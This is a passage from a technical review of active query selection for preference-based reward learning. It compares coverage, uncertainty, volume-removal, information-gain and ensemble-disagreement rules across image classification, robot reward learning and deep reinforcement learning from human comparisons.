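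ProbCover, from Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, aims for coverage more directly. It draws a ball of fixed radius around every image in feature space, picks the image whose ball contains the most others, marks those as covered and repeats. The justification is a bound for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example:

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

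Coverage is the share of the data inside the chosen balls, and purity is the share of points whose surrounding ball contains only one class. If the balls cover 60% of the data with 95% purity, the error is at most 45%. A larger radius increases coverage but lowers purity, so ProbCover uses the largest radius at which an estimated 95% of balls are pure. It estimates purity by treating clusters as classes.

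The same bound helps explain why Core-set, an older coverage rule, does badly with few labels. Core-set covers every point using the smallest radius possible, so it has to include remote points. When Yehuda and colleagues used it to choose 5 of 600 points, it picked only outliers. ProbCover's results, however, depend heavily on the radius. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) presents MaxHerding, which reduces this dependence by letting coverage fade gradually with distance.

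### One rule for every budget

If small and large budgets need opposite rules, a practitioner has to know which kind of budget applies. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, try to remove that decision with a rule that changes as labels accumulate. It chooses the set S of labelled items that maximises

average over pool items x of [ U(x) · max over s in S of exp(−‖g(x) − g(s)‖² / σ²) ].

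U(x) is the model's uncertainty about x, and g maps an item to its features. The exponential measures how well the nearest labelled item covers x, so the rule favours items that are close to many uncertain ones. Two settings shift the rule's emphasis from coverage to uncertainty.

The method divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. It chooses the temperature that makes the model's confidence best match its accuracy on labels held back from training. A model with few labels is usually overconfident, so the temperature is high and flattens the differences in uncertainty. Suppose the model's raw scores for two classes differ by 2 on one image and by 0.2 on another. If the uncertainty U is 1 minus the gap between the two class probabilities, then at a temperature of 1 it is 0.24 for the first image and 0.90 for the second. At a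 temperature of 10, the values become 0.90 and 0.99. Uncertainty then hardly affects the ranking, and the method behaves like MaxHerding.

The other setting is the radius σ, which equals the smallest distance between any two labelled items and shrinks as more items are labelled. A labelled item gives a neighbour one unit away 37% coverage at σ = 1, but almost none at σ = 0.25. When σ is that small, each selected item covers only itself, so the rule picks the most uncertain items.

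On CIFAR-10, the average lead over random sampling, in percentage points, was:

| Rule | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −1.8 | −1.6 | +2.2 |
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Core-set | −2.7 | −13 | −10 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 |

The reversal is clear, and Uncertainty Herding avoids it. Across five datasets, it led by 3.1 to 11.2 points with small budgets and by 0.8 to 3.0 points with large ones. Adjusting its two settings matters, since a version with both fixed lost to MaxHerding with small budgets and to margin sampling with large ones. However, Bae and colleagues set the boundaries between budget sizes by hand, so readers can't use the table to predict where the reversal will occur in a new problem.

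With strong pretrained features, the reversal between small and large label budgets may come earlier or disappear. On ImageNet with a small budget and pretrained features, margin sampling beat random sampling by 1.8 points, while MaxHerding beat it by 10.6. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (2024) gave every rule the same random first batch and found no reversal. On two datasets, uncertainty rules were competitive with TypiClust by the second round and later overtook it. With such features, the cold-start problem may last only one batch.

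### Cold start in preference queries

Coverage rules don't transfer unchanged to preference queries. ProbCover's bound is useful when nearby items have the same label, but when two options are nearly tied, answers vary even if the same query is repeated. Part of TypiClust's gain comes from not missing classes, which doesn't apply here because a set of comparisons can't miss a class. Direct evidence is scarce, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither coverage rules nor hybrids in online DPO.

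Researchers working on preference learning have mostly tried to give the model a better starting point. Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025), in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, do this without human answers. They find the direction along which the data vary most (the first principal component), rank items along it and train a model on the resulting artificial comparisons. On five datasets, including football players' market prices and students' grades, this model predicted 79 to 87% of comparisons correctly before receiving a real label.

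A warm start from a principal component works when the features rise and fall together with the quality of interest, as indicators of wealth often do. Someone still has to specify which end of the component is better, because its direction is arbitrary. After the warm start, the researchers added 50 to 800 answers from a simulated annotator, using uncertainty to choose the queries. On every dataset, this beat both random and uncertainty-based selection starting from a blank model. But they didn't test the warm start with random queries, so it's unclear whether choosing the queries helped.

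A language model can also supply the starting point. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) prompted one to state a new user's trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted the replies into reward weights. Across seven datasets, accuracy before the user had made any choice was 5 to 40 points higher than with an uninformed starting point. On most of the datasets, describing only the task worked almost as well as including details about the user.

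By one measure of prediction quality, the language model's knowledge was as useful as survey data from about 6 to 40 people. Its uncertainty estimates were much worse. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold before the learner could respond properly to real choices. With the original ranges, an information-gain rule would have assigned little value to questions about the trade-offs, because the ranges implied that they were almost settled.

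*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Its system learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together, such as a liking for detail and for worked examples. It then asks a new user up to five direct questions about how a language model should answer, each covering one criterion, rather than asking for comparisons. The users were simulated.

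Giving every user the response that suits the average user achieved 72 to 82% of the possible improvement over a generic response, with no questions asked. Asking five chosen questions raised this to 77 to 87%. When both methods used the same learned correlations, chosen questions closed 24% of the remaining gap and random questions closed 21%, so choosing the questions meant needing about one fewer per user. Without the correlations, results stayed close to the average-user result however many questions users were asked.

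In robotics, the query pool may be almost empty at first because the robot hasn't yet done anything worth comparing. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) therefore lets the policy explore before training any reward model, then draws queries uniformly at random.

### How large a random first batch, and when to switch

The simplest remedy is random warm-up, drawing the first batch at random and selecting actively after that, but a very small first batch isn't enough. In Hacohen and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainty rules began with random batches of as few as one image per class on average and still did no better than random sampling in the following rounds. TypiClust beat them even when it also began with a random batch.

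For image classification, *Bridging Diversity and Uncertainty in Active learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (2024) suggests using TypiClust for about 20 labels per category (200 on CIFAR-10) and then switching to margin sampling. The best time to switch was earlier when the starting budget was larger.

Preference queries have no categories to count, but the number of reward features sets a minimum number of labels, since fewer than five comparisons can't separate the effects of five features. Theoretical guarantees can require far more. The confidence intervals that Zhao and Jun rely on are valid only after a burn-in that grows roughly with the square of the number of features. For five features and 95% confidence, their condition can't hold before about 17,800 answers. That is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer labels can be enough in practice. Zhou and Biyik started with only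 8 labelled pairs, and information gain still matched or beat random sampling. Features from a language model may number in the thousands, too many for a random batch of practical size to determine every weight, so much depends on how the reward model handles directions that the labelled comparisons don't yet cover.

A practitioner can check whether the model's uncertainty is reliable enough to guide selection by testing the model on randomly drawn pairs held back from training. Among pairs where the model gives one option an 80% chance, people should choose that option about 80% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the uncertainty isn't yet reliable enough to use. The temperature in Uncertainty Herding is an automatic version of this check.

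Testing directly which strategy works better is harder. SelectAL, a method from *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited …* (2023), compares how typical, atypical and random selections affect a network's accuracy. Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce it and got extremely inconsistent results. Small test sets are one likely reason. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, a test on 100 labeled examples has a standard error of 4.3 points, which is larger than most of the gains it is meant to detect. Reducing the error to one point takes nearly 1,900 labeled examples, which could easily exceed the number that active selection saves.

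Tracking how the model changes during training requires fewer extra labels. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) treats the unstable early phase as over once a measure of change stays below a threshold for several rounds. It uses this signal to decide when to stop retraining the network from scratch, not when to change the selection rule. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) also reports that phase shifts can be detected from the learning dynamics. It adds that switching from coverage rules to uncertainty rules in time could save computation, because coverage rules scale much worse.

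Drawing part of every batch at random makes the results depend less on choosing the right time to switch from random to uncertainty-based selection. The random pairs can also be used to test the model without extra labelling, provided that the practitioner records its predictions for them before training on their labels.

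## How large are the gains when a robot's reward has only a few parameters?

Active selection has had its clearest successes with robots whose reward is a weighted sum of a few hand-made features. In simulation, robots can learn the weights from fewer answers with good selection rules than with random sampling. There is less evidence from real people. In one study with a real robot arm, active selection raised the share of people's choices that the model predicted correctly from 62% to 74%. Most other user studies compared active rules only with each other or had no comparison.

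### Why the setting is favourable

In this work, the reward of a drive or arm movement ξ is R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ). Φ(ξ) lists the features of the movement, such as its speed and distance from obstacles, and w gives each feature a weight. The learner's belief is a probability distribution over w, which a program can represent with about a thousand sampled weight vectors. A simulator can also generate movements on demand, so the learner isn't limited to a pool of recorded ones.

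Cold start is a much smaller problem here than with a neural network. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length up to 1, so its uncertainty is meaningful even before the first answer. It then updates by Bayes' rule after each answer.

Random sampling wastes more queries as the learner narrows down the possible weights. Suppose the person always answers correctly, and the difference between the two options' features is equally likely to point in any direction. A random query then distinguishes two candidate weight vectors separated by an angle θ with probability θ/180°, which is half of all queries at 90°, one in 18 at 10°, and one in 180 at 1°. An active learner can instead look for queries that distinguish the remaining candidates, much as binary search did for the commuter's price.

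Human error reduces the advantage of active selection. When a query separates two similar weight vectors, both vectors give its two movements nearly equal rewards, so a person's answer is unreliable unless the movements differ greatly in their features.

### Volume removal on a driving task

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied volume removal to this problem. After each answer, their learner multiplies the plausibility of every weight vector by the probability that this vector gave to the answer. The total plausibility lost is the "volume removed". If the learner expects answer A with probability P(A), then hearing A removes a share 1 − P(A) of the volume. The person could give either answer, so the rule chooses the query that maximises the smaller of the two losses:

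min(P(A), P(B)).

If the learner expects a query's two answers to be equally likely, either answer removes half the volume of possible reward parameters. If it expects a 90:10 split, the likelier answer removes only 10%. An optimiser searches for evenly split queries by adjusting the cars' starting positions, the other car's manoeuvre and the two drives that the person will compare.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the thesis that includes this work, describes the experiment in detail. The reward had five features: staying on the road, staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A simulated annotator that knew the true weights and never made mistakes answered up to 200 queries. Success was measured by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones. Alignment starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the sampled weights point in the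 same direction as the true ones.

Volume removal beat a "non-active" baseline, with a t statistic of 122.4 over 2,000 paired measurements. That implies an average lead of about 2.7 times the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 2,000 pairs may have come from ten runs, each measured after every one of 200 queries. If so, the measurements within a run are far from independent, and the reported p value (below 0.0001) overstates the certainty.

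The baseline was also adaptive rather than random. It drew two weight vectors from the current belief, computed the best drive under each and asked the person to compare the two drives, so it used what the learner already knew in much the same way as double Thompson sampling. Sadigh chose it because fully random drives would have been a weak comparison. The result therefore shows that volume removal beat another adaptive rule, but it doesn't measure the lead over random queries.

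Synthesising new drives for each query also beat choosing from a fixed set of sampled queries, by about 0.8 standard deviations on the same calculation. This advantage disappeared when the algorithms could choose any difference in features without having to find two drives that produced it, though active selection still helped.

### Queries that nobody can answer

Volume removal wrongly gives a perfect score to a query that compares two copies of the same motion, because of how it measures volume. Every weight vector gives each answer to such a query a probability of one half, so either answer halves the plausibility of every vector. This counts as removing half of the volume, the most that any query can guarantee, but the vectors' relative plausibility does not change. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that such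 a query always maximises the volume-removal objective.

The rule doesn't just tolerate nearly identical options but can prefer them to useful ones. For example, suppose the learner gives an 80% chance to a passenger liking speed (a weight of +2) and a 20% chance to her disliking it (−2). Two possible queries show her drives that differ only in speed, by one unit or by a tenth of a unit. The volume column gives the expected volume removed, 2 · P(A) · P(B), which ranks queries in the same order as the smaller of the two losses:

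| Difference in speed | Expected chance that she picks the faster drive | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 73% | 0.40 | 0.32 bits |
| 0.1 units | 53% | 0.50 | 0.005 bits |

Volume removal picks the second query, although its answer gives about a seventieth as much information, because making the two drives more alike brings the expected split closer to 50:50, whatever the learner believes. Information gain scores the second query close to zero, because even a learner who knew her true weight would still have 0.99 bits of uncertainty about her answer, compared with 0.53 bits for the first query. Two identical drives score exactly zero under information gain, the lowest possible value.

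Volume removal nevertheless worked in practice, and *Asking Easy Questions* offers an explanation. The optimiser usually gets stuck at a local optimum instead of reaching the useless global one, and the query it finds there may be informative. A better optimiser could therefore make the method worse.

The flaw also weakens a theoretical guarantee. Sadigh proved that, ignoring sampling and optimisation errors, greedy volume removal removes a share 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would, if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many queries. Reaching 95% takes three times as many. But Bıyık and colleagues point out that the guarantee implies little about how much the robot learns, since a useless query can remove half of the volume. *Asking Easy Questions* had claimed a similar guarantee for information gain, but the later paper withdraws it because the proof needs adaptive submodularity,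 a property that information gain lacks.

### Wrong answers and what users said

*Asking Easy Questions* compared the two rules in simulation on four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. Each comparison used 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights, a pool of 500,000 queries, and a simulated annotator whose mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry model. Choosing queries by information gain led to significantly faster learning on all four tasks.

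The next table gives the average number of wrong answers per run. An answer is wrong if the annotator picked the option with the lower true reward. In the last two columns, the annotator could also answer "about equal".

| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, "about equal" allowed | Information gain, "about equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract control | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
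| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Reaching | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

When the annotator had to choose, information gain led to 31 to 53% fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random queries. Information gain therefore mostly avoided the unusually hard queries that volume removal had produced. The main comparison was between these two active rules, so information gain's faster learning here does not measure a gain over random sampling.

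The tests with people had the same limitation. Fifteen people answered queries about simulated driving and tossing, and 12 answered queries about a real Fetch arm. Each person received 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced each query. People rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end, they saw the best movement under each set of learned weights for these two tasks, and on average they preferred the one based on the information-gain weights.

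In a separate study by Bıyık and colleagues, fifteen people trained the Fetch arm using volume removal, with one demonstration and 15 active queries. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each query, and one found it "tricky" to understand the comparison questions. Bıyık and colleagues also cite later research in which information-gain queries, which are easy to answer, could lead people to underestimate what the robot had learned.

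Starting from one demonstration saved 10 to 25 queries in simulations with eight repetitions. A learner that had the demonstration and then asked 10 queries reached the same alignment as a learner without it that asked 30 queries on the driving task, 35 on a lunar-landing task and 20 on the reaching task. Both learners chose their queries by volume removal, so the saving came entirely from the better starting point. On the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three worked less well than one.

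Information gain can also determine when the learner should stop. If each query carries a penalty in the same units as information, the learner should stop once no query's information gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a learner that selects by information gain. Setting the penalty is harder, and they tuned it on 100 simulated users before testing it on 100 others.

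### Selecting ten queries at once

The long waits come from solving a new optimisation problem after every answer. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, shorten them by choosing ten queries at a time from a pool of 500,000. Generating queries one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds per query, depending on the task, and the batch methods cut this to about 3 or 4 seconds. In four minutes of computation on the driving task, the one-at-a-time method generates about 6 queries and the batch methods generate about 70.

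The 2018 conference version of this work introduced simple ways to keep near copies out of a batch. One of them, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar queries among the high scorers and drops the less informative one. The 2024 version adds a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. For two queries with information scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s (between 0 and 1), the method's score for the pair is, in the simplest case,

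q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²).

Two queries that each provide 0.3 bits and have a similarity of 0.9 score 0.0015. Replacing one with a query that provides 0.2 bits but has a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the score to 0.0036, so the method selects the more varied pair.

The tests covered five tasks, each with 100 random sets of true weights. Most runs had 60 queries, and the simulated annotator made no errors. The new method did best among the batch methods on every task except lunar landing, where successive elimination did better. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries was generally the worst option. The new method also clearly beat random queries from the same pool when learning was measured against computing time over the first four minutes, even though random queries need no optimisation.

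Generating queries one at a time gave less consistent results. On the tossing and lunar-landing tasks, it performed poorly because the optimiser failed to find good queries. This qualifies Sadigh's finding that synthesised drives beat a fixed set, since synthesis depends on how well the optimiser works. The method's results are also harder to interpret because it differed from random sampling in both the selection rule and the source of the queries.

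Ten people then answered 150 queries each on the driving and tossing tasks. The queries were chosen by successive elimination with volume removal. The researchers judged 70 answers enough for sensible driving and 100 enough for tossing, but they didn't test random queries, so we can't tell how many of those would have been enough. The batch methods are now part of APReL, a Python library for active preference-based learning. Researchers can use it to combine them with different selection objectives, including volume removal and regret, which makes it easier to compare ways of selecting queries while holding everything else fixed.

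### A real robot and a random arm

A weighted sum of features can't represent a preference for a middle value of a feature. If reward rises with the speed of a shot, the best shot is always the fastest, even when the target is halfway across the table. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which assumes only that options with similar features have similar rewards. It estimates the reward of every option and how uncertain each estimate is.

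The user study described in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* is the most direct evidence about real people in this setting. A Fetch robot varied the speed and angle with which it hit a ball, and people compared its shots. The study tested three learners: a Gaussian process with active queries, the same model with random queries, and a weighted sum with active queries. After 50 queries, the robot performed the best shot according to each learner, and people rated the results.

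With active queries, the Gaussian process predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy, against 62% with random queries. Guessing would be right half the time, so active selection doubled the margin over chance. People rated the shots learned from active queries 6.9 on average, against 5.1 for those learned from random queries. Both conditions used the same kind of model, so the gain comes from the choice of queries. The gain is substantial, but the task had only two features. Bıyık and colleagues caution that active learning can lose its advantage in models with many parameters.

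### Learning the weights or learning the behaviour

Most of these studies measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones, but users care about what the robot does. For example, a delivery robot might choose between Route A, which takes 10 minutes and passes three crowded places, and Route B, which takes 14 minutes and passes none. If each crowded place counts as c extra minutes, Route A is better whenever c is below 1.33.

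If the true value of c is 1.3 and the robot's estimate is 0.1, the estimate is badly wrong but the robot still takes the right route. If the true value is 0.5 and the estimate is 1.4, the error in c is smaller, but the robot takes Route B and incurs a penalty of 14 instead of 11.5, so its regret is the difference, 2.5.

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) uses regret both to choose queries and to judge the result. Each query is based on the two sets of weights for which acting on one would be the biggest mistake if the other were true, and the person is shown the best path under each. Two identical paths have zero regret, so this rule also avoids the useless queries that volume removal can produce. It leaves out questions about differences in weights that wouldn't change the robot's path, which seems the right priority when the robot has one fixed job. The weights matter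 more for a robot that will face new situations, because a difference that doesn't change its path on the current map could change it on a new one.

The choice of measure can affect how large a gain looks. Once the learner's estimate is good enough to produce the right path, improving alignment further doesn't help the user. An active rule can therefore still score higher on alignment long after random sampling has learned to produce the same behaviour.

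### What the experiments leave untested

The simulations nearly always draw the true reward from the same family that the learner is fitting. The batch study, for example, generated random weights for the same features its learner used. A real passenger might care about something those features leave out, such as how closely the car passes cyclists. The learner will then attribute her answers to the wrong features, and a selection rule based on the resulting belief may stop choosing queries about things that still matter. Sadigh saw a hint of this problem in a usability study. People answered ten queries each, starting from a reference set of weights, and most ended up with very similar weights. She attributed this to the limits of the features and the simulator.

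Active selection also benefits from annotators that never make mistakes, since they can answer even the closest comparison correctly. The batch study used such annotators to remove the effect of noise. It is unclear whether the gains survive the errors of real people, and this problem also affects neural rewards and language models.

The gains also depend on the quality of the query pool. The 500,000 queries in the batch study came from movements generated by random actions, and random steering or joint movements rarely produce an informative comparison. If only one query in five is informative, a rule that skips the uninformative ones needs a fifth as many answers, even if it can't rank the rest. A designer could get much of that saving by removing uninformative queries from the pool before sampling at random. According to the batch study, poor movements can still reveal the true reward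 if the queries cover the range of features, but random sampling from such a pool isn't necessarily a strong baseline.

Small user studies can reliably detect only large effects. When ten people each try two methods, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation of the paired differences. With 101 people, the test has the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) recruited 101 participants online and measured both alignment and regret. It examined what human teachers contribute rather than comparing active and random queries, but a comparison with as many participants could detect much smaller gains than the robot-arm experiment found.

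## Do the gains last when the reward is a neural network trained for control tasks and games?

When the reward is a neural network, active selection still beats random sampling on some tasks, but on many others it makes no difference, and on a few it does worse. A network can learn its own features, so designers don't have to list in advance everything that matters. But active selection worked well for simpler robot rewards because the learner only had to track a belief over a few weights. With a network, it has to estimate its uncertainty about thousands of parameters, and that estimate may be poor. The policy also usually trains alongside the reward model, so the pool of queries changes as the behaviour does.

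### Disagreement on simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different random resamples of answers about which of two clips was better. For each batch of queries, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept the 10% on which the networks' predictions varied most. To test this rule, they replaced it with random draws and kept everything else the same, including the ensemble of three networks. The test covered eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 labels and five runs each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels and three runs each. A simulated annotator answered the queries, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward.

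The results were mixed. The paper presents them as learning curves, with no count of wins and losses and no significance tests, and states that in some tasks the rule "actually impairs performance". *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), a master's thesis written to explain this result, describes the rule as improving performance on some tasks, making no significant difference on others, and occasionally harming it. Training was less stable on learned rewards than on the true reward, so with three or five runs per task, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

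Two other changes had clearer effects, and both affect what a query can show, whichever rule picks it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the queries at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. On the robotics tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips for the same number of answers.

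*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several annotators with conflicting preferences, found a similar result. It compared uniform sampling with an entropy rule that also chose from ten times as many candidates. The entropy rule brought a modest gain, but uniform sampling alone achieved most of the attainable return. The amount of behaviour each query covered mattered much more than the sampling rule.

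The savings were also worth little in these games. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a run cost about $25. Halving the labels would have saved $18, and the extra computing for a slow selection rule could easily cost that much.

A year later, three of the same researchers dropped the rule. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) drew clips uniformly at random because ensemble disagreement "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed updates to the reward model. They give no figures for this, so it is evidence of what experienced practitioners chose, but others can't check the result.

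The reduction in labels came from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person playing the game. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where exploration is hard, agents trained on preferences alone made no progress. A selection rule can't solve that problem, because it can only choose among clips of things the agent has already done.

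### What made PEBBLE efficient

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reported a large improvement in how much a simulated robot learns from each label. On three walking and running tasks, their method with 1,400 labels performed as well as the same learning algorithm given the true reward. Even with more labels, their version of the 2017 method performed worse than its own learning algorithm did with the true reward.

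PEBBLE selects queries by entropy, so this could look like a victory for active selection. But the rival method was active too, since it selected queries by ensemble disagreement. PEBBLE also differs from it in two other ways:

1. Before the first query, the agent explores without any task, earning a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first queries then show varied behaviour instead of the aimless movements of an untrained policy.
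2. The agent stores all its past experience. Whenever the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for that experience, so the policy can keep learning from it.

On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues added these parts one at a time. Recalculating old rewards improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further. They then tested the selection rule separately, with ten runs per task:

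| Task | Entropy or disagreement compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| Quadruped | Better |
| Walker, Cheetah | No extra gain |
| Drawer Close, Window Open (robot arm) | Little difference |
| Door Open, Button Press, Sweep Into, Drawer Open (robot arm) | Generally better |

Active selection therefore helped on roughly five of nine tasks, and Lee and colleagues describe the four without a gain as the simpler ones. The simulated annotator made no mistakes, which favours active selection. (B-Pref, a later benchmark, adds simulated annotators that do make mistakes.)

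### Why the difficulty of the task matters

Clarke tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results of 2017, starting with CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. None of the four acquisition functions tested needed significantly fewer labels than random sampling to solve it. BALD, the information-gain rule, did no better with dropout than with an ensemble. Selecting one query at a time instead of ten improved BALD, but not enough to beat random sampling.

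This result is more likely due to CartPole being too easy than to useless uncertainty estimates. About 30 labels were enough to solve it, so random sampling had nearly solved the task before the uncertainty estimates became reliable. To test the estimates, Clarke added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50. Random sampling wasted about half its queries on the copies and needed more labels, while BALD did about as well as before, so the estimates were evidently good enough to detect repeats.

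Active selection beat random sampling on a four-by-four grid containing a goal and a square of lava. When the agent moved at random, about 95% of clips earned no reward, 4% ended in the lava and 1% reached the goal. This result comes from only three runs, and one of the acquisition functions did much worse than another. In a single run on an easier grid without lava, where 17% of clips reached the goal, active selection had no advantage.

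Active selection can help most when informative comparisons are too rare for random sampling to find many, but common enough to appear among the candidates. If 1% of clips reach the goal, about 2% of random pairs include such a clip. On average, a random batch of ten queries then contains 0.2 of these pairs, while a set of 100 candidates contains about two. A rule that chooses its ten queries from those candidates can therefore ask about the goal up to ten times as often. But if only one pair in 10,000 is informative, 99% of such candidate sets contain none, and even a perfect rule has nothing to select.

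The number of labels matters in a similar way. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared disagreement with random sampling on recorded movements of a simulated running robot. Starting from 50 random queries, disagreement scored 41.6 and random sampling scored 34.2. The lead was smaller with 25 starting queries, probably too few to train a useful ensemble, and with 100, which may have been enough to learn the reward without active selection. This pattern comes from one task, but it fits the results on CartPole.

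### Five ways to represent uncertainty

Zhou and Biyik kept the pool fixed and trained only the reward model, so they could test how the gain from active selection depends on the way a network represents its uncertainty. Each of their five methods produces many plausible versions of the reward network:

- An ensemble trains five networks separately.
- Dropout trains one network and switches off random parts of it for each prediction.
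- The Laplace method trains one network, then uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far its weights could change and still fit the answers.
- Last-layer sampling trains the whole network but represents uncertainty only in the final layer, drawing plausible weights for it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling procedure.
- The Kalman filter, the paper's own method, restricts changes in the weights to 200 directions and updates a bell-shaped distribution over them after each answer.

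They ran each method on all 12 control tasks, with queries chosen by information gain and with random queries, and used one-sided bootstrap tests to compare the areas under the learning curves. The first two columns of numbers below give the results of those tests. The last two show how far each version's score fell behind the actively queried filter, which did best. (The figures for random queries combine two rounded differences, so they could be off by about 0.01.)

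| Method | Gain from active selection | p value | Behind the best, active queries | Behind the best, random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | +0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Laplace | +0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Last-layer sampling | +0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Kalman filter | +0.01 | 0.077 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Three of the five methods gained significantly from active selection. The filter only matched its random version, and dropout did slightly worse with active queries, but the difference was too small to establish harm. An appendix states that all five active versions outperformed their random ones under information gain, which is more than the paper's tests support.

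The choice of model mattered more than the choice of queries. The filter scored higher with random queries than the ensemble did with actively selected ones.

The filter may have gained little from active selection because it already performed well, leaving less for well-chosen queries to improve. It often started far ahead of the other methods, and Zhou and Biyik suggest that it overfitted less to the eight warm-up labels. On one task with three seeds, the filter also had the lowest calibration error, meaning that its predicted probabilities best matched how often its predictions were right. Good uncertainty estimates therefore don't guarantee a large gain from using them to select queries.

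Poor estimates don't help either. In a smaller test of active learning, a dropout model that averaged five predictions finished with a log-likelihood of −0.77 on held-out queries, worse than the −0.69 it would have scored by giving every answer a 50% chance. The uncertainty of such a model seems unlikely to identify useful questions. However, the Laplace method scored almost as badly as dropout in the main experiment and still gained from active selection, so accuracy doesn't fully explain the pattern.

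The ensemble's large gain may also be harder to get while the policy is training. *PB²* (2025) reports that reward ensembles quickly lose diversity in that setting. Once the networks make similar predictions, even where all of them are wrong, their disagreement can no longer be used to find the missing data.

The gains were less consistent outside the main experiment. On three tasks with camera images, the filter's results with active and random queries varied by task, though active selection looked promising overall. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowd workers, no active version beat its random counterpart.

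### Why disagreement can pick the wrong pairs

Information gain was the best acquisition function overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. When Zhou and Biyik selected queries by disagreement or entropy instead, neither of the two best methods, the filter and last-layer sampling, beat its random version. Under disagreement, the filter did especially badly on two tasks, one with a robot hand twirling a pen and one with a large maze.

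One likely reason is the way they measured disagreement. They took the variance of the models' predicted winners, which discards how confident each model is. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) gives the formula: if a share p of the models predicts that A will win, the score is p(1 − p). Here is how it ranks two invented queries for an ensemble of three:

| Each model's probability that A wins | Votes for A | Disagreement score | Information gain |
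|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, 51%, 51% | 2 of 3 | 0.22 | 0.0003 bits |
| 55%, 75%, 95% | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.11 bits |

For the first pair, all three models give A a probability close to 50%, but they fall on both sides of it, so the pair gets the highest score possible with three models. Their probabilities for the second pair differ much more, but its score is zero because all of them are above 50%. Scoring pairs by the variance of the probabilities would rank the second pair higher, as information gain does.

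Voting is even cruder with a small ensemble. With three models, a pair scores 0 if they all agree and 0.22 if they split. If 30% of the candidates split the vote and the experimenter needs only 10%, selection amounts to random sampling from the split pairs, many of which could be near-ties.

### What happened to the policies

Finally, Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies on recorded movements, with five seeds per task. The policies performed similarly whether the queries had been random or active, and they matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true reward. Better-scoring reward models therefore didn't lead to better behaviour here, and Zhou and Biyik note the same disconnect in earlier work on control and language models.

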